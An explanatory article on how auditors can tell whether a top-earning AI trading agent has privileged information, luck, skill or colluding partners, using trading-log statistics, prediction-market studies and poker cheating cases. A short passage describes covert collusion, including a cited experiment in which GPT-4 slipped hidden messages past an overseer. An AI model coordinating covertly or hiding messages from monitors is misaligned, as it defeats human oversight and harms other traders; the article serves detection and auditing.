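# Detecting hidden informational advantages among AI agents from their trading outcomes

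## What a trading log shows and what an auditor wants to know

An informational advantage in trading is knowledge about an asset's value that the other side of the trade lacks. Economists have built formal models of such advantages since the 1980s, and exchanges and regulators search order records for unlawful ones. That search now extends to software agents built on large language models, which have also begun to trade. Suppose one agent keeps earning more than the others over many trades. Call this lasting difference in average earnings a payoff gap, and call whoever examines the record the auditor, who may be an exchange, a regulator, a platform or a researcher. The auditor wants to know whether the top-earning agent has information it should not have, has an understanding with other agents, or neither.

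A February 2026 market on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on events, illustrates the difficulty. Traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, would attend the Super Bowl. A YES contract paid 1 dollar if he attended and nothing otherwise, and a NO contract did the reverse, so the YES price in cents was a rough probability that he would attend. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Is This Insider Information?* (2026), members of a fraternity at the University of Miami began betting that he would not. Two of the bettors traced the tip to a fraternity brother who is Bezos's stepson, though neither had heard it from him directly, and he reportedly placed no trades. The tip spread through the fraternity house, the alumni network and at least one other campus. YES fell from about 70 cents to below 30, and Bezos did not attend. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection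 in Prediction Markets*, count 888,006 contracts traded in the week before the market settled. A NO contract cost about 30 cents when YES was at 70, so the earliest NO buyers made roughly 70 cents per contract, while those who bought after YES fell made about 30.

Kalshi ran a similar market on the actor Mark Wahlberg. A rumour that he would attend began in fraternities at Clemson University, where his daughter was a student. It drew more than $24 million of trading, more than the 32 other celebrities on the list combined. The rumour was false, and the students who bet on it lost their money. Before the game, the orders in the two markets would have looked much alike, because in both markets students bet heavily on one side in the belief that somebody's family had talked. Kalshi was investigating both markets when the Journal published its story.

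A trading log records which accounts traded, what they bought or sold, the prices, and the payoffs. Kalshi's log is unusually good for financial data. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that every trade record gives the side taken by the trader who accepted a standing offer, and that every contract settles at $1 or nothing, so a researcher can compute the exact profit or loss on each trade. The auditor still has to infer what a trader knew and whom the trader had spoken to, because the log doesn't record either.

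AI agents already trade for people in large numbers. Robinhood (2026) opened its brokerage to customers' own agents in May. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that the company began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September. These agents run on OpenAI and Anthropic models and take instructions in plain English. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their own agents, and agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day on the platform. The brokerages eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let users connect agents.

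An auditor can read the code of a conventional trading algorithm, but a language-model agent has no written rule to read. Asking the agent for its reasons is of limited help, because they can differ from the process that produced the trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence about trading agents by how much an auditor can trust it, with the agent's own reasoning at the bottom and records from an exchange, a broker or a blockchain at the top. An exchange's log is therefore the most trustworthy evidence the auditor has, although the paper notes that the order trail still shows what an agent ordered "but no longer why".

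### Private information, privileged information and collusion

Private information is knowledge relevant to an asset's value that others lack and that the price does not yet reflect. A trader might get it by studying shipping data for a month or by overhearing a chief executive in a lift. Trading on it, lawfully or not, is informed trading. Bartlett and O'Hara use the term in this wide sense, which covers both insider trading and trading based on one's own research.

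Privileged information is private information that the market's rules forbid the agent to hold or to trade on. Whether information is privileged depends on those rules and on how the holder got it, and neither can be read from the trades. Kalshi has drawn the line in different places. Popular Information's *Bad Bunny’s dancers, Kalshi, and the insider trading problem* reports that Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, suggested it was "fair game" for the singer Bad Bunny to reveal a song in advance to people betting on it. Asked for comment, the company replied that participants in large events often sign confidentiality agreements, and that it can be insider trading when someone with a legal duty not to disclose information discloses it. On that reading, the same song title could be merely private information for the singer but privileged information for a dancer under contract, even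 if the two placed identical bets. Trading outcomes can therefore show at best that an agent was informed, and the auditor needs a fact from outside the log to call the information privileged.

Agreements between agents raise a parallel problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe collusion as, roughly, secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others. The yardstick for it is the competitive benchmark, meaning the prices or profits that one would expect if every agent acted independently in its own interest. Economists usually divide collusion into explicit and tacit according to whether the parties communicate. For an auditor it also matters whether the communication is legible, which gives three cases:

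- In open collusion, agents agree on prices or trades in messages that the auditor can read.
- In tacit collusion, agents keep prices away from the competitive benchmark without any agreement or message. Each may simply have learned that undercutting the others does not pay.
- In covert collusion, agents coordinate through a channel that the auditor cannot read, such as a hidden meaning in ordinary-looking text.

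Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues on covert collusion, in which GPT-4, now several generations old, got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. Hammond and colleagues also warn that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for AI agents. Two agents' decisions can be correlated because the agents exchanged a message or because a common cause influenced both. Robinhood's customers choose from a short menu of models, so thousands of agents there may share one underlying model and react to the same news in similar ways without communicating.

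### Why private information pays

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed where an informed trader's profit comes from. In a simple version of their model, an asset will turn out to be worth $0 or $1 with equal chance. A dealer posts an ask, the price at which anyone may buy one unit, and a bid, the price at which anyone may sell one. Traders arrive anonymously, one at a time. A share m of them know the final value, and they buy if it is $1 and sell if it is $0. The others are noise traders, whose orders carry no information about the value. They trade for reasons such as needing cash or hedging another risk, and they are as likely to buy as to sell. Competition from other dealers keeps the dealer's expected profit at zero.

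The dealer cannot see who is buying, but the purchase is itself a piece of news. An informed purchase happens with probability m/2, since the trader must be informed and the asset must be worth 1. A noise purchase happens with probability (1 − m)/2. Together these make 1/2. The asset is worth 1 in all of the informed purchases and in half of the noise purchases, so the chance that it is worth 1, given that somebody has just bought it, is

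[m/2 + (1 − m)/4] ÷ 1/2 = (1 + m)/2.

The dealer breaks even at that ask. The same steps for a sale give a bid of (1 − m)/2, so the spread between the two prices is m.

If one trader in ten is informed (m = 0.1), the ask is 55 cents and the bid is 45. A noise trader who buys pays 55 cents for something worth 50 on average and so loses 5 cents, and a noise trader who sells loses the same. An informed trader buys at 55 only when the asset is worth 100, and gains 45. Among 100 traders, the 10 informed ones gain 450 cents, the 90 noise traders lose 450, and the dealer breaks even. Adverse selection is the economists' term for the loss from trading against someone who knows more. Here the dealer suffers it first and passes it on to the noise traders through the spread. The gap between an informed trader's result and a noise trader's is 50 cents a trade whatever the value of m. A larger m reduces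 the informed trader's gain and increases the noise trader's loss by the same amount.

The advantage also wears off. After one purchase, the dealer's estimate of the value rises from 50 to 55 cents, and the next buyer faces an ask of about 60. Glosten and Milgrom find that doubling a small share of informed traders roughly doubles the spread, and that the price then absorbs nearly everything they know in a quarter as many trades. One piece of private information therefore yields a limited profit. An agent that stays ahead over hundreds of separate contracts either keeps getting new information or earns its money some other way.

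Most private information is far from certain. Lovo (2025), in *Market Microstructure*, gives the prices when informed traders have a signal that is right with probability r. With even odds on the asset, his formula for the ask reduces to 1/2 + m(r − 1/2). If m stays at 0.1, the ask falls from 55 cents when the signal is always right to 50.5 cents when it is right 55% of the time. Each informed trader then gains 4.5 cents a trade, and each noise trader loses half a cent. Such weak information is still profitable, but it hardly moves the dealer's prices, so an auditor who looks only at the spread could easily miss it.

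### Other reasons for a payoff gap

An auditor has to weigh six explanations for an agent's strong trading results: private information, luck, ability, speed, payment for supplying liquidity or bearing risk, and collusion. Luck is on the list because, among many agents, some will finish well ahead by chance.

Ability is harder to rule out because it can produce the same trades as private information. Glosten and Milgrom call their informed traders "insiders" but add that they may just be people who are good at processing public information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 small prediction markets, each with three language-model traders who received private signals that together settled the question. An agent's profit rose with its model's score on a general capability index and fell as the group's average score rose. An auditor who saw only the profits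 could easily mistake a more capable model for one with better sources.

Speed means acting on public news before the price reflects it. A fast agent knows only what others could have read, but for a few seconds its orders look just like those of an agent with a tip.

A trader can also profit by providing a service. One who posts standing offers lets others trade when they like, and bears the risk of whatever they sell. Lovo describes a model by Biais in which no trader has private information and the dealers are risk-averse. The lowest price at which a dealer will sell q units is γσ²q above the highest price at which the same dealer will buy them, where γ is the dealer's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of the asset's value. A dealer in such a market can earn a steady profit without private information.

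Kalshi's records support this. Bartlett and O'Hara find that in markets about a single person or company, traders who post standing offers win on 63.4% of contracts. They lose more on a bad contract (23.13 cents) than they gain on a good one (16.34), but still earn an average of 1.91 cents per contract. In markets on broad matters such as stock indices or inflation, where inside knowledge is scarcer, they earn only 0.82 cents. Liquidity suppliers therefore earn more where better-informed traders are more likely to be on the other side, because customers in those markets overpay for YES by enough to cover what the informed traders take. This profit is more a surplus from optimistic customers than a fee for supplying liquidity, but it goes to whoever holds the standing offers, and it comes with a high win rate.

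Finally, collusion moves money from outsiders to the group, for instance when two sellers stop undercutting each other. It can be hard to distinguish from shared information. The fraternity brothers in Miami all traded in the same direction, but they needed only a common tip to do so.

### The case of agent A

Suppose 20 language-model agents each trade 600 contracts on one platform. A contract costs 50 cents, whichever side the agent takes, and pays 1 dollar or nothing. An agent with no useful information and average luck wins half of its contracts and breaks even. Agent A, the best of the 20, wins 55%, or 330 wins and 270 losses, for a net gain of 30 dollars on an outlay of 300. The auditor should calculate whether chance alone could put the best of 20 agents that far ahead before asking whether Agent A had hidden information.

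If agent A does have private information, the total of 330 doesn't show what kind. An agent would average 330 wins with a signal that is right 55% of the time on every contract, or with certain knowledge of 60 contracts and a coin toss on each of the other 540. The first agent might just be a competent forecaster. The second would resemble the bettors in Miami, who had ordinary results on most days but always won when someone had tipped them off.

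## Ruling out luck

To rule out luck, the auditor works out how often an agent with no advantage would do as well as agent A, which won 330 of its 600 contracts. Each contract brings a gain or a loss of 50 cents, so the profit on a single contract has a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter around an average) of 50 cents. An average over many contracts scatters less. If the contracts are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the average over n contracts is 50/√n cents, which is 2.04 cents for n = 600. Agent A averaged a profit of 5 cents, so its result lies

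z = 5 / 2.04 = 2.45

standard deviations above zero. An agent with no advantage gets a z-score that high about 0.7% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. Agent A passes easily, provided that it is the only agent under suspicion.

Most records mix contracts bought at different prices, so the number of wins is a poor guide. The Jerusalem Post reports that more than 73% of prediction-market outcomes resolve as NO, so an agent that always bought NO could win nearly three contracts in four without knowing anything. The auditor should instead compare each result with the contract's price. If prices are fair, a contract that costs p dollars pays 1 dollar with probability p, so its profit has a mean of zero and a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the total profit by the square root of the summed variances gives a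 z-score for any mixture of prices. For agent A, the z-score is 30 / √(600 × 0.25), which is again 2.45.

Prices are not always fair, though. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap contracts win far too rarely for buyers to break even after fees, while expensive ones yield small positive returns. An uninformed agent that bought only expensive contracts would therefore make a small profit, which would become statistically significant over enough contracts. Standing offers also earned a small average profit in the Kalshi markets that Bartlett and O'Hara studied. A safer baseline than zero is the average return of everyone who bought at similar prices with the same type of order.

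### How long a record the auditor needs

The 5% threshold limits false positives, meaning honest agents that the test flags. The auditor also wants power, which is the probability that the test flags an agent that really has an advantage. The number of trades needed for a given power is

n = (z_alpha + z_power)² s² / edge²

Here s is the standard deviation of the profit on one trade, and the edge is the agent's true average profit per trade. The result has to exceed z_alpha, which is 1.645 for a 5% threshold. z_power is how far above z_alpha the agent's expected result must be to give the agent a good chance of passing, and it is 0.84 for an 80% chance (80% power). With an edge of 5 cents and a standard deviation of 50 cents, the formula gives about 620 trades.

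Small advantages are very hard to confirm because the formula squares the edge. Confirming an edge of 1 cent takes about 15,500 trades, 25 times as many as an edge of 5 cents. For an agent that knew every outcome in advance, five contracts at 50 cents would be enough, since the chance of winning all five by luck is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

### The best of many agents

The auditor noticed Agent A because it had the highest score of 20 agents. If none of the 20 had any advantage, the best of them would still win about 323 contracts on average. An agent without an advantage has a 99.3% chance of scoring below A, so the chance that all 20 would is 0.993^20, or about 87%. The chance that the best of 20 would do at least as well as A by luck alone is therefore about 13%.

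This calculation treats the agents as independent. If they all ran on the same model and placed the same bets, they would all get the same result, and the chance would fall to 0.7%. However the agents are connected, the chance cannot exceed 20 times 0.7%, or about 14%.

That upper limit is the basis of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of agents tested. With 20 agents, flagging any one of them requires a p-value of 0.25% or less, which keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%. Agent A would have needed 335 wins. The correction protects honest agents but reduces the test's power. If A has a true edge of 5 cents, a record of 600 trades would meet the stricter threshold only about 36% of the time, and restoring 80% power would take about 1,330 trades.

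The number of trades needed from each agent grows slowly with the number of agents tested. For the 150,000 accounts that Robinhood's customers had opened for their own agents, the same formula gives about 3,400 trades each, less than six times the number needed to test a single suspect. Without a correction for testing many agents, a 5% threshold would flag about 7,500 of them even if none had an advantage.

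An auditor who only wants a list of agents to investigate can use a less strict rule. False-discovery control limits the expected share of lucky agents among those flagged, instead of the chance of flagging even one. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/20, the second with 2 × 5%/20, and so on. It finds the last p-value below its threshold and flags that agent and all those before it. If only Agent A had a low p-value, the procedure would not flag it, since 0.7% is above 0.25%. But if four of the 20 agents had each won 330 contracts, the fourth p-value of 0.7% would be below its threshold of 1%, and the procedure would flag all four. Luck would produce an average of 0.14 such agents among 20, so most of the four would probably have a real advantage.

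An uncorrected test can flag many accounts that were only lucky. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) tests for skill in judging when an event will happen, using 13,241 accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. At the 5% level, 7.8% of the accounts had a significant profit, but the paper's estimate of the share with true skill is only 1.4% to 3.8%. By that estimate, at least half of the significant accounts were just lucky.

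Instead of applying any of these corrections, the auditor can test on new data. The auditor names agent A as the suspect based on its first 600 trades, sets those trades aside, and tests A on the trades that follow. With only one suspect to test, about 620 new trades give 80% power to detect a 5-cent edge. The auditor should plan to collect more, because the first result of the best of 20 agents is usually due partly to luck, and A's true edge is probably below 5 cents.

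### Bets that win or lose together

The calculations so far assume that A's 600 contracts are independent bets. Suppose instead that they cover 60 events, with ten contracts on each, and that the ten always win or lose together. The auditor then has only 60 independent observations. The standard deviation of the average rises from 2.04 cents to 6.45 cents, the z-score falls to 0.77, and the p-value rises from 0.7% to about 22%, so the same profit is no longer unusual.

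Partial dependence can also increase the variance of the average. If each event has m contracts and any two of their results have correlation ρ, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the results were independent. With ten contracts per event and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. Agent A's z-score falls to 1.46 and its p-value rises to about 7%, which would not be significant even if A were the only suspect.

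Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, measured how ignoring the dependence between bets on one event affects an audit of many accounts. In October 2026, they simulated trading records with varying degrees of dependence and advantage, so they knew which discoveries were false. When their tests ignored this dependence, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the discoveries were false. When the tests treated related bets as a block and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, the share fell to between 0.4% and 0.6%. This correction is a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that holds under any dependence between the accounts. For 20 agents, it divides every threshold by about 3.6, so it would not flag the four agents with 330 wins each.

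The low error rates apply when the blocks are right. The researcher decides which bets belong together in a simulation, but an auditor on a real platform has to work it out. Even contracts on a president's resignation, a ceasefire and the oil price may all depend on a single decision. For their list of promising Polymarket accounts, Jia and Sun merge all trades on the same underlying event into one observation. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't account for connections between events.

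### Accounts that drop out

The log may show fewer agents than the operator started. Suppose an operator launched 200 agents, shut down the 180 that did worst, and left 20 running. The auditor sees 20 agents and calculates a 13% chance that luck explains the best one. Counting all 200 raises the chance to about 76%. Human traders create the same problem when they abandon a losing account and open another, because the new account doesn't show the earlier losses. The auditor should ask the platform for closed accounts as well as open ones, and ask the operator how many agents it tried.

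Luck can also look persistent if accounts leave after a bad month, because those still there to be measured the next month are disproportionately the ones that did well. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that monthly performance persists modestly, but they warn that sample selection may be the reason.

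Inactive accounts can also make profits look more persistent than they are. Jia and Sun followed 1,101 accounts and found that those with a profit in one week had 2.63 times the odds of a profit in the next. Their best-informed forecast ranked a profitable account above an unprofitable one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That fell to 58% when they left out accounts with exactly zero profit in the previous week. An account that stays idle makes no profit in either week, so idle accounts probably produced much of the apparent persistence.

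### Skill and luck among Polymarket's winners

*Prediction Market Accuracy*, an April 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, tests for luck across a whole market. Its data cover 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. Nechepurenko (2026) describes the method in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*. For each account, the researchers keep every trade's market, size, price and time, but choose at random whether the account bought or sold. They make one random choice per event, so that a bet on Trump to win and a bet on Harris to lose switch together. They repeat this 10,000 times to get a distribution of the profits the account would have made by picking sides at random. If the account's real profit beats at least 95% of these, they call the account a skilled winner.

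| Group | Share of accounts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.1% | profit too large for blind choice |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% | profit within the range of blind choice |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% | loss within the range of blind choice |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% | loss too large for blind choice |
| Market makers | 0.1% | classed separately by how they supply liquidity |

Lucky winners took 69% of all the gains on the platform. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners by profit beat their simulations, so an auditor who investigated the most profitable accounts would spend most of their time on results that luck could explain. About 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. Since about 68% of all accounts lost money, an earlier lucky profit did very little to predict a later one.

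The 3.1% share is weak evidence of skill by itself. With a 5% threshold, as many as 5% of accounts could pass by luck. Fewer do, partly because many accounts have too few events to pass at all, and partly because customers who accept standing offers lose the spread. Persistence is better evidence. Of the accounts that passed on one part of the data, 44% passed again on held-back events, compared with about 10% for mutual-fund managers. If lucky accounts pass the second test 5% of the time, at least 41% of the accounts that passed the first must have had a real advantage. Gómez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts earn profits persistently, which is somewhat too strong because more than half of the accounts that passed once did not pass again.

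Choosing sides at random can also make a preference for favourites look like skill. Suppose an uninformed trader buys ten favourites on ten separate events, each at a fair price of 95 cents. All ten win about 60% of the time. When they do, the test turns a win into a loss each time it switches a buy to a sale, so random choices match the trader's record only once in 1,024 tries on average. If the method works as Nechepurenko describes it, this trader has about a 60% chance of counting as skilled, and the same chance again on the next ten events. Jia and Sun found a preference for high prices in 40% of the promising accounts they could assess for it, so some of the 44% persistence may reflect this preference. The test would avoid the problem if it left the trades as they were and drew each outcome at random with the probability that the price implies.

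*Whether Is Not When* gives a more cautious figure for persistence, though only for timing profits. It splits the record by date, selects accounts using the earlier half and tests them on the later half. In the later half, 22.5% of the selected accounts were significant, compared with 9.0% of the others. The difference is large enough to show that some traders have a real edge, whether from ability or information, but more than three-quarters of the selected accounts did not repeat their result.

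Failing such a test does not clear an account either. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information to bet on the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They allege a profit of about $409,881 on thirteen Polymarket trades. The paper by Gómez-Cram and his co-authors includes an account whose profit matches the indictment to the dollar, and their test labels it a lucky winner. The account traded on essentially one event, so choosing a side at random would match its result half the time, however large the profit. For that probability to fall below 5%, an account needs at least five events, all profitable, and Nechepurenko notes that the main analysis requires ten.

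### Two poker sites where the win rate was enough

In 2007 and 2008, players at two online poker sites, Absolute Poker and UltimateBet, caught opponents who could see everyone's face-down cards. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008) reports the results of an investigation by The Washington Post and CBS's 60 Minutes. At Absolute Poker, an account called Potripper won all 20 hands in the final of a tournament with a $1,000 entry fee and collected $428,520. According to Freakonomics' *How Not to Cheat*, the suspect accounts won money about 100 times faster than a good player could reasonably expect.

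The loser of that final asked for his hand histories and received a spreadsheet of 65,000 lines. Other players decoded it and found betting that made sense only if Potripper knew the other hands. Schneier (2007), in *Cheating in Online Poker*, points to a graph of how aggressively each player bet on the last card, where one point lies far from the rest. He also describes how the players traced an observer's account to the servers that hosted the site. After repeated public denials, the company admitted a breach and refunded $1.6 million.

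Information Security News reports that NioNio, the suspected account at UltimateBet, won $300,000 in 3,000 hands and finished ahead in 13 of 14 recorded sessions. Michael Josem, an Australian player, compared its results with those of 870 other accounts. The session count alone would not have justified suspicion. If each session were a coin toss, an account would have about a 0.09% chance of winning at least 13 of 14, but the chance that at least one of 871 accounts did so would be about 55%. The win rate was much stronger evidence. Another player calculated that it was about as likely as winning the Powerball jackpot three days in a row, which remains implausible after any correction for the number of players. Card Player reports that UltimateBet's own investigation found abnormally high winning statistics in February 2008, a month after the company learned of the suspicions.

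Outcomes were informative at these sites because the advantage was enormous. By the sample-size formula, an edge 100 times as large can be detected in 10,000 times fewer hands, if the scatter is the same. The sites dealt thousands of hands quickly, and shuffled cards have known odds. Hundreds of honest accounts showed how much a skilled player could win, and skill doesn't let a player see face-down cards. The cheats also played for the highest stakes, where there are few players and most know each other, so victims soon compared their experiences. At Absolute Poker, the cheats didn't disguise their winning at first. According to Freakonomics, they tried to lose some of the money back only after other players had noticed the cheating. Serge Ravitch, one of the players who investigated, told the reporters that nobody would have suspected Potripper if the account had lost a few hands. Freakonomics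 likewise judged that a cheat who won at reasonable rates would have been nearly undetectable.

Even so, the cheating at UltimateBet lasted about four years and cost players more than $20 million. The company exempted the cheaters' accounts from its normal scrutiny because they had VIP status, and the cheaters used as many as 88 screen names. Splitting a record evenly among 88 accounts gives each one a z-score equal to that of the whole record divided by √88, or about 9.4. An auditor can recover the lost statistical power by pooling the accounts, but only after learning that they are linked.

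## Separating information from ability

If a longer record confirms that agent A wins 55% of its 50-cent contracts, the auditor can work out how much A must know to win that often, then check whether a capable agent could have learned as much from public sources.

### How much a signal is worth

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before they become common knowledge. The teams are evenly matched, and the gambler can still bet at even odds. If the wire is always accurate, he bets all his money on each game and doubles it every time.

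Now suppose that the wire is right with probability q. Betting everything would eventually ruin him, so he stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital on each game. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, the average growth per bet, counted in doublings, approaches

G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f).

The best fraction is f = 2q − 1, which gives

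G_max = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This is also the formula for the mutual information between the wire's signal and the result, which is how much the signal on average reduces uncertainty about the result. It is measured in bits, and a gambler who receives one bit per bet doubles their money each time.

| Signal is right | Best stake (share of capital) | Bits per bet | Growth of capital over 100 bets |
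|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 1.65 times |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 7.5 times |
| 80% | 60% | 0.278 | 235 million times |

Kelly proves the same result for any number of outcomes when the odds are fair, meaning they match the true probabilities. In a market, fair odds correspond to a price that reflects all public information. The maximum growth rate of an agent's wealth then equals the mutual information between its private signal and the outcome.

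No way of staking beats the limit in the long run, so an auditor can also treat an agent's observed growth as a lower bound on the information it had beyond the price. Agent A didn't reinvest its winnings, but if it had staked 10% of its capital on each contract, its 330 wins and 270 losses would have multiplied that capital by 20. That is 4.3 bits over the whole record, or 0.007 per contract. The estimate is rough because an agent with a true win rate of 51.7% could plausibly get the same 330 wins by luck, and that rate would correspond to only 0.0008 bits per contract.

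The lower bound can also be far below the amount of information an agent has. If A knew 60 outcomes for certain and guessed the rest, it had 60 bits of information, about 14 times the estimate. The estimate would be this low because A staked the same amount on every contract. If it had bet more on the 60 it knew, its capital would have grown faster and the estimate would have been higher. Trading costs hide information too. If fees raise the price of a 50-cent contract to 55 cents, a signal that is right 55% of the time earns nothing.

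### When the price leaves out public facts

Kelly expected odds to be roughly fair, because bettors would rush to take any that were too generous, pushing them back. He also showed that when odds are not fair, the gambler's best growth is the sum of the growth available to someone who knows the true probabilities but has no private wire, and the mutual information from the wire.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, but a careful reading of the public record would put its chance of paying out at 60%. An agent that does this reading can grow its wealth by 0.029 bits per bet. An agent with a private signal that is right 60% of the time can achieve the same growth in a market where 50 cents is the fair price. Both agents win 60% of their 50-cent contracts, so the auditor cannot tell from their stakes, prices and payoffs which one had the private signal.

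As Nechepurenko points out, the test that picked out 3.1% of Polymarket's accounts as skilled winners does not distinguish an account that is good at finding wrong prices in basketball markets from one trading on classified information. Traders can also profit without a view about the outcome. If YES and NO together cost less than a dollar, buying both guarantees a gain. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites an estimate by Mamageishvili and colleagues of about $40 million in profits from this and similar strategies on prediction markets.

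Even in the stock market, traders who process public information well can profit greatly from it. Stanford's business school describes an "AI analyst" that Ed deHaan and three colleagues built to adjust mutual funds' portfolios using only public data. For 1990 to 2020, it added $17.1 million per fund per quarter, while the human managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million. The result surprised the researchers so much that they spent a year looking for a mistake. The trades were simulated, so the figure doesn't show what a real fund would have earned, but it suggests that large profits don't always come from secret sources.

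The auditor needs to estimate how well an agent could do with public information alone, and subtract that from the agent's actual performance. Suppose public information supports a 55% win rate at even odds, which corresponds to 0.007 bits per contract. If an agent wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to 0.029 bits, the unexplained part is 0.022 bits per contract.

### Running copies on public data

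An auditor can rerun an AI agent's trading without the suspected tip. Nobody can do this for a human trader, so estimating how a human would have done without the tip is largely guesswork. The auditor sets up, say, 99 copies of agent A with the same model, instructions and tools, and gives them an archive of public data that stops at the moment of each decision. The copies should choose, at the prices of the time, from every contract A could have traded, including those it passed over, because a tip can reveal which contracts to trade as well as which side to take.

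If A had only public data, it is effectively another copy and equally likely to finish in any of the 100 places, so it would come first by chance 1% of the time. Because A and its copies face the same outcomes, the auditor also doesn't have to decide which contracts win or lose together. If the auditor picked A for its high profits, the auditor still has to test it on new trades.

The contracts on which A disagreed with its copies are the most informative. Suppose A took the opposite side from most of its copies on 120 of its 600 contracts and won 75 of those 120. Without extra information, A should win about half at most, and it would win 75 or more about 0.4% of the time. Those 120 contracts also give the auditor a short list of events to investigate.

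The comparison is more reliable the more closely the copies match A, because any other advantage A has will look like private information. The software around the model has to match too, for example. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five trading systems that all ran on GPT-4o. They changed the news, prices and indicators given to each system and counted how many predictions stayed the same. The share ranged from 69% for TradingAgents to 82% for FinMem. The same model can evidently respond differently to the same change in its data, depending on the instructions and tools around it.

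An auditor who replaces an agent's model with a closely related one could mistake a difference in bargaining style for a difference in information. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded over five rounds, each knowing only its own limit price. By the last round, agents running on GPT-5.4 mini had captured 91% of the possible gains from trade, against 67% for those on the larger GPT-5.4. The larger model's agents often improved their offers one cent at a time without ever closing the deal.

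A language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to put past trades and notes into each new prompt. If the auditor copies those notes exactly and one contains a tip, every copy of A receives the tip and A's results look ordinary. Letting the copies build up their own notes from public data is safer. Copying A's tools creates the same problem if they include a private data feed.

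To account for speed, the archive must record when each item reached A. If A trades within a second of a headline and the archive records only the minute, the copies may receive the news too early or too late.

A gap that remains after these checks is good evidence of private information, though the information may be lawful. To find its source, the auditor would have to change what A can see.

### What ability earned in an experiment

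Galanis's prediction markets show how large a payoff gap can be when no agent has better sources. Three agents each started with £1,000 and took turns trading with an automated dealer that adjusted its price by a fixed formula. The answer to each market's question depended on three yes-or-no facts, and every agent received the same number of private signals about them. Each agent had to infer what the others knew from how their trades moved the price.

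In the easiest design, YES paid if at least two of three facts were true, and each agent knew one of them. If the first agent knew its fact was true, it should put the chance of YES at 75% and trade until the price reached 75 cents. The second agent could infer from that price that the first agent's fact was true and, if its own was too, push the price to a dollar.

Galanis used four designs, which he calls information structures. In January 2026, he ran 1,772 markets with eight models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. In April, he added 576 markets using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then among the most capable models available. The table gives the share of markets whose final price was within 10 cents of the correct value.

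| Structure | YES pays if | Each agent knows | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are true | one fact | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | all three are true (one is false) | one fact | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | all three are true (they are) | one fact | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very Hard | exactly two are true (all three are) | two facts | 22.2% | 16.7% |

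Galanis compared profits with a capability index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the January models scored between 7 and 46. Each extra point on an agent's own score was associated with £14.08 more profit per market, and each extra point on the average score of its group of three was associated with £11.02 less. Because an agent's own score also raises the group average, an agent with a score 10 points higher would be expected to earn about £104 more per market against the same two opponents. This is a tenth of its starting capital, earned without better access to information.

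The estimate is less secure than it looks because only four of the 12 teams can be used to separate an agent's own score from its group's average. In the other eight, all three agents ran on the same model. In the four mixed teams, each model always traded in the same position. The full regression explained only 6% of the variation in profits, so a capability score is of little use in predicting who will win a particular market.

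Trading order also affected profits. After adjusting for the other conditions, Galanis estimates that the agent trading third made about £20, while the first lost £58 and the second lost £100. This is partly because the third agent's signal alone was enough to determine the answer in the Medium structure. An auditor's copies would therefore have to trade in the same position as the suspect.

The Very Hard results suggest that comparing an agent with its copies would be most convincing when the answer is hard to deduce from trades. Each agent saw two true facts and needed the third, which it could in principle deduce from the others' trades. Even the April models rarely did so, and 66% of their markets ended within 10 cents of 50 cents. If one agent kept betting confidently on the right answer while its copies stayed near 50 cents, the most likely explanation would be that it had seen the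 third fact. The same success in the Medium structure would not be suspicious, because every April market there reached the right price.

### Outcomes hidden in the training data

A language model also carries information from its training text. If that text covers the test period, the information may include what happened then. Researchers call the resulting error look-ahead bias. It is a familiar problem in backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have traded in the past.

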